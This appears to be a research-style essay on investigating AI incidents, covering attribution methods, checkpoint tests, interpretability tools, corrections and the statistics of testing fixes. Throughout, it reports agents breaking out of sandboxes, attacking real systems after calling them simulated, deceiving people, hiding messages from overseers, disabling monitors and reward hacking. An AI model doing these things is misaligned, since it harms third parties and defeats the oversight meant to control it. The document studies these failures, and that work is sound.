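In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, a tool that takes an answer from one of the institute's open models and finds word-for-word matches in the training data, searching trillions of tokens within seconds. A match shows that the model could have learned a phrase from a document, but the model might have written the same phrase without training on that document.

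Reading every training example may also fail to reveal the cause. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues made a model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists and used them to fine-tune a copy of the original model. The copy's preference for owls rose from about 12 percent to over 60 percent, although the lists contained nothing about owls. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different starting weights.

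*Training-data attribution* tries to measure each example's effect instead of its resemblance to the output. The best-known method uses *influence functions*, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted from statistics for modern machine learning in 2017. They ask how the finished model would change if one training example had counted slightly more. Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the model's error on example *z* with weights $\theta$, and let $f(\theta)$ be the quantity under investigation, such as the log-probability of a harmful command. The influence of *z* on *f* is

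$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta)$$

Here $\nabla L$ shows how the error on *z* changes as each weight changes, and $\nabla f$ shows the same for the harmful command. *H*, the Hessian, describes how the average error over all the training data curves as the weights move. Its inverse accounts for the effect of the other examples. The weights move easily in directions that barely affect the error on those examples, and hardly at all in directions that would raise it sharply. Removing *z* from a training set of *N* examples should change *f* by about $-I_f(z)/N$.

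The formula approximates the effect of retraining without a given training example. Suppose a model has a single weight, which training sets to the average of 1, 2, 3 and 10, which is 4. The influence of the 10 on the weight is 10 − 4 = 6, so the formula predicts that removing it will lower the weight by 6/4, to 2.5. Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives 2. The formula correctly predicts a decrease but underestimates it, because it assumes a small change to the data and removing one of four numbers is a large one. With thousands of numbers, the error would be negligible.

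Language models cause two further problems, the first of which is the memory and computation required. For a model with a billion weights, *H* has a billion times a billion entries, so nobody can store it, let alone invert it. Roger Grosse, Juhan Bae and colleagues at Anthropic used an approximation in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) and applied it to models with up to 52 billion weights. They still needed $\nabla L$ for every example they considered. Computing it for all the training data would take about as much computation as training on the data once, so they searched only part of the data.

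In their experiments, when a model answered that it did not want to be shut down, the training passages that most influenced a small model mainly shared words with the answer, while those that most influenced the largest model shared its themes, such as survival and machines with humanlike feelings. But influence was usually spread over a great many passages, so removing the top few would have changed little.

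Influence functions can also be inaccurate, because the formula assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the error and that a small change to the data would move it to a nearby minimum. Training of large models usually stops before reaching a minimum, and repeating it with different random draws can produce a different solution. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae and colleagues found that influence functions often match poorly with the results of retraining from scratch. They are better at estimating how the finished model would change if someone adjusted it slightly to forget a training example while keeping its other predictions close to what they were.

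Researchers now usually check a method for tracing outputs to training data by repeatedly removing a random part of the data, retraining the model and correlating the predicted changes with the real ones. Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom wrote in *MAGIC* (2025) that existing methods' estimates for large models often correlate only weakly with the truth. Their own method made nearly perfect predictions in tests on small models and on fine-tuning, which are far from the full training of a model like Mythos 5. The method works backwards through every step of the training run, so the developer must be able to repeat that run exactly, and it needs a new calculation for each output under investigation.

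A passage can also influence a model's output without appearing to explain it. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Tyler Chang and colleagues traced the facts learned by a model with 8 billion weights through more than 160 billion training tokens. An ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated a fact, while the influence method was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to produce the fact when it was trained on them again. The second property matters more for an investigation, but readers of an official report would be hard to persuade with passages that have no visible connection to the failure.

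### Testing checkpoints and retraining

Investigators can also look for the stage of training at which a behaviour appeared, rather than for individual examples. To find it, developers can run the same test on each saved checkpoint. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, did this for a version of OpenAI's o3 that had gone through reinforcement learning for ability but no safety training (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*).

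The researchers wanted to know whether the model was trying to do what people wanted or whatever its grader, the program that scored it, would reward. Both aims usually lead to the same behaviour in training, so the researchers couldn't tell them apart from behaviour alone. Telling the model what the grader rewards may not help either, because a capable model can recognise the test and answer accordingly.

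To change the model's beliefs, the researchers wrote large sets of artificial documents and used them to fine-tune two copies of each checkpoint. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
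|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint followed the grader much more closely. In a related experiment on coding style, the preference for the grader over users or developers also tended to grow during training. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and developers, the model's preference between them changed comparatively little. This control makes it less likely that later checkpoints simply learn more readily from any new document.

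However, the documents also made both copies of the early checkpoint break the promise less often than it did before fine-tuning, perhaps because so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent. The difference between the copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone. The study also covers only one training run, and the published o3 was trained further.

Searching the chains of thought would have missed some of this. In other tests, the two checkpoints wrote about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent.

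Adding training data can test a suspected cause directly. Højmark and colleagues compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that other researchers had trained to reward hack, or get high scores by exploiting flaws in tasks. Instilling opposite beliefs about the grader changed the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and the reward-hacking version's by 86 points.

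Anthropic ran a similar comparison for the attack on Hugging Face. It built a simplified simulation in which the only way to finish the task was to carry out the attack. None of eight ordinary Claude models, including Mythos 5, did so, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained in reward hacking attacked in 38 percent of runs. So reward hacking in training can produce a model that will carry out such an attack, though the experiment doesn't establish whether this happened with OpenAI's research model. Because Mythos 5 never attacked in this simulation, its own failure seems to have had a different source or needed other conditions.

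Retraining is partly random, so investigators can't tell from one retrained model whether a small change came from the data or from chance. Even a partial training run for a large model is expensive, so they usually retrain from a late checkpoint and have very few retrained models to compare.

### Anthropic's search for the origin of the bias

Anthropic used several of these methods to look for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It hadn't measured this habit closely before the incidents, so it built a test from 12 scenarios that tended to provoke it. It ran each scenario five times per model and had a grader score the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). In a typical bad answer, the model argued that publishing a package to a registry "isn't really 'attacking' the registry".

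| Model | Average score (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Seven earlier models, from Claude Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.8 | 4.5 to 5.9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2.4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1.6 |

In the 12 scenarios testing for a bias towards convenient conclusions, Mythos 5 did much worse than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, but better than the seven older models. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the worst, yet it took severely harmful action in only 21 percent of runs of the simulated hacking exercise, compared with 82 percent for Mythos 5. The bias therefore can't fully explain the difference between them. Mythos 5 may have been more reckless once it had an excuse, or better able to carry out the plans it had excused. Alternatively, the scenarios may have measured something other than what went wrong in the incident.

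Anthropic then used a classifier (a model instructed to flag a certain kind of reasoning) to search the records of reinforcement learning for episodes in which a model recognised a rule, argued its way around it and broke it. Such episodes made up between 1.7 and 4.1 percent of training, depending on the model and stage. In 42 percent of those from Mythos 5, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check what it was doing. In another 19 percent, it made up an excuse to quit. It argued that nothing around it was real, as in the incident, in only 0.5 percent.

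If training had rewarded these arguments, they should have become more common as it went on. In Mythos 5 they fell from 3.4 percent of episodes early in training to 2.0 percent late in training, and they didn't clearly rise in any model. This is the main reason Anthropic thinks reinforcement learning didn't encourage them.

A separate search found behavior more like the incident. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it by saying the setting was simulated. Most of these episodes came from tasks on mock websites and applications, some of which had flaws that made the intended solution impossible. The model guessed passwords, reset other people's accounts and, in one case, paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card because "it's a sandbox anyway". Within these groups of tasks, the share of such episodes fell from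 0.65 percent early in training to 0.14 percent later.

The falling rates are good evidence against a reward that applied throughout training, but weaker evidence against one that came from a few faulty tasks. The mentions of goblins spread from a reward that applied to a single personality. Even at a rate of one in 4,000, a training run of ten million episodes would contain 2,500 such episodes. The classifier also depended on reasoning that the model had written out. A more direct test would compare scores for the same task with and without the excuse, as OpenAI did with its creature words.

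Several of the highest rates came early in reinforcement learning. Opus 5, for example, averaged 4.4 on the 12 scenarios at an early stage and 1.7 at the end. The habit may therefore have begun in the first steps of reinforcement learning or in the earlier training on ordinary text and example answers. Anthropic's published measurements don't go back that far.

Anthropic has a plausible partial explanation. Most training tasks are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right. It may then make the same assumption whenever it is unsure. That would explain why the model mistakenly believed it was in a simulation, but not why it treated harm as acceptable in one.

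### A change that Anthropic regrets

Anthropic also found a decision that probably made Mythos 5 worse. It had trained two versions of the model, the first of which included a few tasks designed to teach restraint. In these tasks, a legitimate obstacle made success impossible, and the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic worried that the tasks were making the model lazy, and left them out of the second version. The second version did slightly worse on safety tests, but the decline was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, so it became Mythos 5.

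Anthropic later resumed training from a midway checkpoint with a wider range of such tasks. The checkpoint had averaged about 5.2 on the 12 scenarios. The new branch ended at 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left the tasks out.

This experiment found something that reduces the bias, but it did not show where the bias came from. Under the definitions in Annex 13, leaving the tasks out would count as a contributing factor, because including them would have made the failure less likely. It would not count as a root cause, because the improved branch still reasoned badly in some runs. The experiment also involved only one new branch, so part of the 1.3-point difference could be chance.

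The choice between the two original versions is even harder to interpret because the second version also had a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions. A model that has learned not to ask might be more inclined to settle its own doubts about whether a target is real. Anthropic doesn't make this argument, but training one branch with the penalty and one without would test it.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

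The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had an incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so the configuration error behind Anthropic's incidents can't explain this one.

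In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test as a simulation. Mythos 5 again often decided that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but AISI found similar results in models from other companies.

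Other companies' models behaved similarly, and one faulty task in Anthropic's training would not affect them. Part of the explanation may therefore lie in something that developers have in common, such as training agents mostly in simulated settings. The models could also have developed similar behaviour for different reasons.

METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents covers transcripts from before and after the incidents, so METR could look for earlier signs of the same behavior. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend it. METR's separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was much narrower. It relied only on that report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication.

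The three searches had very different starting points.

| | Goblins | Sycophantic update | Mythos 5's biased reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to recognise it | Search for a word | Read the answers | Judge whether an argument is fair |
| Where it was concentrated | One personality setting | One update | Several models and many kinds of task |
| What to compare it with | Outputs for the same task without the word | The previous version | Models trained on different mixtures of tasks |
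| Result | One score, which favoured creatures | Several changes in combination | No single root cause |

### Reading the model's internal activity

Interpretability provides evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. Anthropic applied two tools to Mythos 5's internal numbers, or activations.

A *natural language autoencoder* learns to turn a model's activation into a paragraph of English and then rebuild the activation from that paragraph. The paragraph can contain details that help with the rebuilding but aren't true of the model, which is known as confabulation.

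The *template lens* is simpler. For a given word, it takes the average activation just before that word in a large collection of text, and measures how closely the model's current activation resembles that average. A high score for "perhaps" suggests the model was in a state that often comes before "perhaps", whether or not it went on to write the word.

Anthropic examined 234 actions for which Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly described its surroundings as simulated. In 44 of them (19 percent), the autoencoder's description indicated that something was real, although the nearby text didn't discuss whether it was. For example, when the model wrote that it was on a simulated payment page, the description was of a real checkout page that had just loaded. The template lens found signs of uncertainty at 11.6 percent of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared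 with 8.2 percent in similar control sentences.

These results fit the idea that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down, but the word "real" could have another meaning in such a description. A "real checkout page" may be a working page instead of an error message, and a model could represent that while believing the whole website was a simulation. To interpret the 19 percent, an investigator also needs to know how often the autoencoder gives the same signal in exercises that truly are simulated. If that rate were also 19 percent, the finding wouldn't be evidence of unwritten doubts. Anthropic's account gives a control figure for the template lens but not for this result.

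The autoencoder also produced descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic counted such a signal as stable if it covered at least ten tokens in three of five repeated descriptions. The signal was stable in 103 (about 4 percent) of the 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had told a questioner that its actions were harmless and its surroundings simulated. Anthropic points out that this could be innocent, since the model was writing an argument for continuing and the description may only restate that argument.

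Anthropic tried to rule this out with the internal research model. In 210 answers, that model said it would spare a real target but carried on anyway, and ten of those answers had a stable signal of rationalisation. The signal was absent from the answers in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. The comparison is sensible, but it is weak if few answers were of this second kind. If they were only the 15 remaining answers to the same question, there was nearly a 50% chance that none would have the signal, even if it were equally common in both groups.

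For these reasons, Anthropic called the results on Mythos 5 inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that the model's statements didn't reflect its internal state. It gives such results more weight when both tools support the same conclusion. In an investigation, they are mainly useful for choosing where to intervene. If some pattern of activity represents the belief that the target is real, researchers can strengthen that pattern during replays and measure how often the model still fails to stop.

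### Tracing a conclusion step by step

Circuit tracing is an attempt to follow how one piece of a model's internal activity leads to another. Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic set out a method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They train a simpler substitute for parts of the model, built from millions of *features*, patterns that tend to correspond to a recognisable idea. For a single prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next token, and draw the result as a graph. Then they strengthen or suppress features in the original model to check whether the output changes as expected from the graph.

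*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, gives a simple example. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for Texas, which led to the answer "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

Another example resembles Mythos 5's failure on a small scale. A user asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and mentioned having got 4. Haiku can't calculate such a cosine, but it wrote that the value was 0.8, which gives exactly 4. The written steps looked normal, and only the graph showed that Haiku had divided the user's answer by 5 and presented the result as a calculation.

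Investigators would like to do the same with Mythos 5. At action 81 it wrote that the protection on the package registry's sign-up page "smells like the REAL internet". One action later it was fairly confident that it was in a simulation. A trace might show whether that conclusion came from the evidence or from the plan the model was already following.

The method isn't ready for this. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In the test model that Ameisen and colleagues used, the largest substitute model predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time, so each graph needs correction terms that nobody can interpret. A person needed several hours to understand a graph even for a prompt of a few dozen words, and Mythos 5 had taken 81 actions before it reached this point.

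The graphs also treat the model's attention as fixed, so they show what the model did with the passages it used, but not why it used those and not others. That is a large part of the question in the Mythos 5 case, because the model had plenty of evidence and used very little of it.

It is easier to judge how well these methods work together when someone already knows the right answer. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in the systems that score AI answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective, using interpretability, searches of the data and questions to the model. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find it. The task was easier than a real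 investigation in one respect, because the training data included documents describing the flaws the model had learned to exploit.

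## Recommending a correction and checking that it works

Investigators of an AI failure usually have to recommend a correction before anyone can fully explain what happened. The 737 investigators did the same, but their corrections were easy to describe and inspect. The US regulator ordered airlines to add a jammed-rudder procedure to the flight manual and to replace the old valves. In 2002 it ordered a new rudder control system for every 737 and gave airlines six years to install it. A mechanic could confirm from the part number that the old valve had been replaced and record this in the logbook.

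To correct a failure, a developer can change what a language model has access to, its instructions, which actions other software allows, or its weights, but can't remove a faulty part. An inspector can directly test whether a network block works. With the other changes, the model may still fail some of the time, so someone has to measure the failure rate before and after the change.

### What a developer can change

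The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Change | What investigators need to know about the cause | Time to take effect | What it may break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions and isolation | The route the agent took | Hours to days | Legitimate work that needs the same access |
| Instructions | What the model misunderstood or never learned | Minutes | Behaviour in unrelated tasks |
| Filters and monitors | What the harmful act looks like | Days to weeks | Legitimate work that looks similar |
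| Training | What encourages the behaviour, or what discourages it | Weeks to months | Usefulness, other abilities, readable reasoning |

Isolation is the correction that depends least on explaining the failure. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI cut all outgoing connections from the affected research environment, and later removed the package server through which the agents had escaped. But a restriction can provoke the behaviour it is meant to contain. In May 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training task needed files from Google Drive but had no internet access, so it tried to break out through the package server.

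Anyone who closes a connection should therefore look for tasks that depended on it and give the agent a way to stop. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its impossible task eight times, but Anthropic had misconfigured the software that should have ended the run, a fault that can be fixed without any theory about the model.

Changing the instructions is the quickest correction and sometimes has a large effect. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI replaced the generic prompts it uses to test research models with the system prompt and scaffolding of its coding product, Codex. Attacks on out-of-scope systems fell to less than 1 percent of their previous rate. Because the prompt and scaffolding changed together, the result doesn't show which of them helped.

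Missing instructions may also have contributed to an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions there after the institute had given agents open internet access without explicitly telling them how they could use it. However, new wording can stop working during a long run, as Anthropic's scope reminder did within three turns, and it can affect unrelated tasks. Ezell and colleagues cite a May 2025 change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok. The change was about one political topic, but it led Grok to bring up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in other conversations.

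A filter only has to recognise the harmful act. The "auto mode" in Anthropic's coding product has a filter that checks each action before the agent carries it out, and Anthropic tested this filter on the transcripts of three incidents. It would have blocked 66 percent of Claude Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the internal research model's, perhaps because that run closely resembled an ordinary security exercise. In a few replays, Opus 4.7 generally stopped its attack after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again.

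Stricter filters would make this kind of test impossible. Anthropic's classifiers for cyberattacks flagged each transcript within the first 7,000 tokens, before the model had done anything wrong, because the instructions described an attack.

Retraining takes longest and can have the widest side effects. Anthropic left the restraint tasks out of Mythos 5's training for fear that they would make the model lazy. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating taught it to hide the reasoning. Such a correction could lower the measured failure rate while removing evidence the next investigator will need.

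### Barriers or explanations

Researchers in systems safety, the study of how whole organisations prevent accidents, would put barriers first. The psychologist James Reason argued in *Human Error: Models and Management* (2000) that organisations can't make people infallible but can change the conditions they work in. He compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, where accidents happen when the holes line up. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson treats accidents as failures of control and asks why the limits on a system's behaviour didn't hold.

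This approach is very useful in practice for AI because one barrier can prevent a failure whichever of several explanations is correct. With a flaw like EchoLeak, it doesn't matter why the assistant follows instructions in a hostile email if it has no permission to send data outside the company.

The opposing argument is that a tendency nobody has explained will cause trouble again somewhere the barrier doesn't cover. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating models' motives, gives the hypothetical example of a model that deletes the code overseeing it. If the model was only confused, perhaps because it was trying to make a program faster, a simple filter that asks a user to approve deletions should be enough, but a model that meant to escape oversight would find a way around the filter.

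Explaining a behaviour can also save money. The essay lists ten cases of alarming behaviour that turned out to have a more innocent explanation. In one, Gemini 3 Pro had instructions to use only a particular tool but disobeyed them when the tool was corrupted, which looked like deliberate deception. The behaviour disappeared when the instructions covered what to do if the tool failed, so the model didn't need retraining.

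Reason's argument applies only partly to language models. A developer can change a model in ways that no airline can change a pilot, even if the results are hard to predict. Agents may also search for holes in the defences around them. Three independent barriers that each fail once in 100 times would all fail at once only one time in a million, but this assumes that the agent has no influence on which ones fail. An agent that is stuck on a task and can try thousands of routes has a much better chance of getting past all three.

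OpenAI's first repair in July shows how quickly this can happen. On July 5, investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of the package server. OpenAI took the server offline, and over two days it removed a shared password from new runs and blocked the vulnerable paths. Tests resumed on July 7. By the next day, agents had reached the internet through a different flaw that nobody had known about. They also rebuilt their message board, this time by putting messages in folder names.

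This supports the view that an unexplained tendency will appear elsewhere, though someone who favours barriers could fairly reply that OpenAI had patched one hole and left the agents connected to the same kind of server. OpenAI had also missed a chance to intervene, since staff had seen the message board on June 27 but the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped its significance when testing resumed. Disconnecting the server entirely, as OpenAI did after July 20, would probably have prevented the attack even if nobody had explained the agents' behaviour.

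Anthropic takes a position between the two sides. It believes isolating the test environments as intended would have prevented its incidents, but also that Claude should behave properly when isolation fails. The second requirement matters because many agents need internet access to be useful, and some tests, like the AI Security Institute's, provide access on purpose.

One of Anthropic's experiments on the research model suggests how such a tendency can survive a narrow correction. When all the evidence in the transcript clearly showed that the internet was real, the model never attacked the targets it had found, but it always went looking for others that might be simulated. Correcting the false belief prevented the attack, but the model still searched for a way to finish the task.

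Investigators should therefore recommend the barrier at once and keep working to explain the failure. How much the explanation matters depends on where the model will be used next. A well-tested barrier may be enough if the model will only run in a sealed test environment, but if customers will connect it to their email and servers, the developer needs to know how it behaves without a barrier.

### OpenAI's plan

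OpenAI grouped its corrections into containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. It designed the containment measures on the assumption that any single control may fail. Risky code has to run inside a virtual machine, with one set of network limits around the machine and another around the whole computing cluster. OpenAI is also developing agents that regularly try to break these controls, because an unrelated change can create a vulnerability after engineers have checked them.

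As part of its monitoring measures, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying behaviour. If the staff who respond to a serious alert can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are now expected to pause the activity by default. The staff on call in June did not do this. OpenAI calculates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

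That calculation comes from an incident OpenAI already understood, so it is an easy test. The monitor also relies on chains of thought, which are harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Admits Its AI Agents Disabled Internal Safety Alerts* reports that OpenAI planned stricter safety requirements after the two October cases in which agents weakened its monitoring, although it had no satisfying explanation for them. That was reasonable, but a monitor that agents can switch off also needs a barrier that stops them from doing so.

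The alignment measures have a better causal basis than one might expect from the rest of the plan. When OpenAI reviewed the research model's training, it found tasks that had rewarded the model for breaking into parts of its surroundings. This behaviour had become more common during one training run. The plan now calls for thresholds at which staff must intervene in a training run.

OpenAI also found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the security test. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some of the unsolved tasks may be impossible. Removing those would take little work and could greatly reduce the pressure to cheat, but the plan doesn't specifically include this step. Anthropic's restraint tasks should help more widely,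 since customers will also give models impossible tasks.

For incident response, OpenAI plans to define which behaviours staff must escalate, and who may stop a run, isolate a system or restart it. This is the least technical part of the plan, but it may be as valuable as the new network controls, given how OpenAI handled the June alert.

### How many runs a before-and-after test needs

To test a change in behaviour, an investigator runs the old and new versions under the same conditions and compares their failure rates. Chance alone will usually produce some difference. Testers commonly choose a 5 percent significance level, so that a useless correction has only a 5 percent chance of appearing to make a difference, and 80 percent power, so that a real improvement of the expected size has an 80 percent chance of showing up. If the rates are $p_1$ before and $p_2$ after, the number of independent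 runs for each version is approximately

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For a fall from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the numerator of the fraction is 0.0149 and the denominator is 0.000025. Multiplying the fraction by 7.85 gives about 4,700 runs per version.

| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Runs needed per version |
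|---|---|---|
| 82% | 31% | 11 |
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1,060 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |

A large reduction in a common failure is easy to confirm. Confirming that a correction has halved a rare failure is much harder. The number of runs needed for each version is about 47 divided by the original failure rate, or 4,700 if the failure occurs in 1% of runs. If each run lasted 20 hours, as in Anthropic's incidents, testing both versions would take more than 21 years in total, so the developer would need to run many copies at once.

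Testing a correction takes fewer runs if each run restarts from a point in the transcript where the failure is common, but the correction may have less effect in a fresh run. Testing the original and corrected versions on the same scenarios also helps, because some scenarios are harder than others.

Testers should choose the number of runs in advance. Someone who checks the results after every hundred runs and stops as soon as they look good will approve useless corrections far more often than the 5 percent of the time the test is meant to allow. Trying many corrections also makes it more likely that a useless one will be approved. On average, one in 20 useless corrections will appear to make a difference, so the one that looks best needs a second test with new runs.

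### What Anthropic's 150 runs show

Anthropic also ran its simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise with seven other models. The only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. In separate scenarios about ordinary programming work, Anthropic measured how often models tried to escape their sandbox, the isolated environment they ran in.

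| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

With 150 runs per model in the security exercise, the 51-point gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 5 is too large to be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 41 to 61 points. Even if runs of the same scenario were so similar that 150 gave only as much information as 40 independent runs, the lower end of the interval would be 32 points. The drop from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 is almost as large and just as well supported.

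The sample is too small to rank the two newer models. Mythos 5.1's rate is 2 percentage points higher than Opus 5's, but the interval for the difference runs from 9 points lower to 13 points higher. Confirming a real difference of 2 points would take about 8,500 runs per model.

The improvement looks smaller when older models are included. Opus 5 did no better in the security exercise than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7, and clearly worse than Sonnet 5. Much of the apparent progress since Mythos 5 reflects how badly Mythos 5 did. Escape attempts in the sandbox test declined more steadily, although Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape more often than Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as the worst model in that test too.

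Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are also different models with different training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of one correction. In one respect this makes the result more convincing, because Anthropic hadn't been tracking biased reasoning closely until it analysed the incidents and so is unlikely to have fitted the newer models to a test of it.

The rates are harder to interpret because the models were often right about their surroundings. In 76 percent of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24 percent, it treated the systems as real but the people as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful action only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation.

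The measured rate may overstate the danger if the test looks artificial, for instance because another language model obviously wrote the messages from supposed colleagues. A model might behave better if it had stronger evidence that the situation was real. But Mythos 5 had strong evidence during the actual incident and still concluded that it was in a test, so a model's correct guess that it is being tested gives little reassurance about how it would behave in a real situation.

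It would help to report both how often each model decides that the setting is fake and how often it then causes harm. A model that decides this in 35 percent of runs and causes harm in 90 percent of those has the same failure rate, 31.5 percent, as a model that decides it in 90 percent of runs and causes harm in 35 percent of those. A more convincing simulation would lower both models' failure rates, but the first model would be more dangerous in a real setting that looked odd, because it nearly always causes harm once it decides that a setting is fake. Anthropic found that both rates were lower in the newer models than in Mythos 5.

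### Replaying the incidents with newer models

Replaying an incident with a newer model is a more direct check. Anthropic restarted three transcripts just before the original model did something harmful and let each model take one turn. The table shows roughly how often the models refrained from doing harm.

| Model taking the next turn | Mythos 5's transcript | Research model's transcript | Opus 4.7's transcript |
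|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | 23% | Near 0% | 17% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | Near 0% | 48% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 82% |

A developer who had replayed only the Mythos 5 transcript would have concluded that Opus 5 had solved the problem. Replaying the research model's transcript showed that it had not, and even the older Opus 4.6 held back on that transcript about 85 percent of the time.

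Anthropic also had other models continue from the point where the research model had called off its attack. The research model itself stopped within ten actions in 5.5 percent of replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 14 percent, and Opus 5 in none. This is the only case in which Anthropic found Opus 5 less likely to back down than the original model. Reliably distinguishing 0 from 5.5 percent takes about 135 replays per model, so the evidence that Opus 5 was no better than the research model is stronger than the evidence that it was worse.

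The different excuses in the transcripts might explain the contrast. Mythos 5 had argued that the internet was simulated, while the research model had decided that neighbouring computers were practice targets for other competitors. Opus 5 may be good at rejecting one excuse and not the other. A replay also makes a model continue from hundreds of actions that it might never have taken itself, so a poor result doesn't show that Opus 5 would have got into that position on its own.

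### Tests that fit one incident too closely

A correction can pass every replay of an incident just because the developer adjusted it until it passed. To reduce this risk, the developer can hold out some test scenarios and run them only once the correction is finished. These scenarios should differ from the incident in more than names and file paths. For the Mythos 5 incident, one scenario could give an agent an accounting task that it can't finish without a colleague's password.

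The scenarios must also be able to reveal an improvement. Even Mythos 5 scored zero in Anthropic's simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, so a zero from a corrected model there is no evidence that the correction worked.

A held-out test gradually stops being held out once a developer uses it regularly. Anthropic has sensibly made its three simulated scenarios a standard part of testing before release, but later models may score better partly because engineers chose training methods that improved those scores. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the companies' alignment tests. An outside evaluator could keep some scenarios secret and replace them after each use.

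The timing of the test also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A correction meant to prevent a similar one has to work on unfinished models too.

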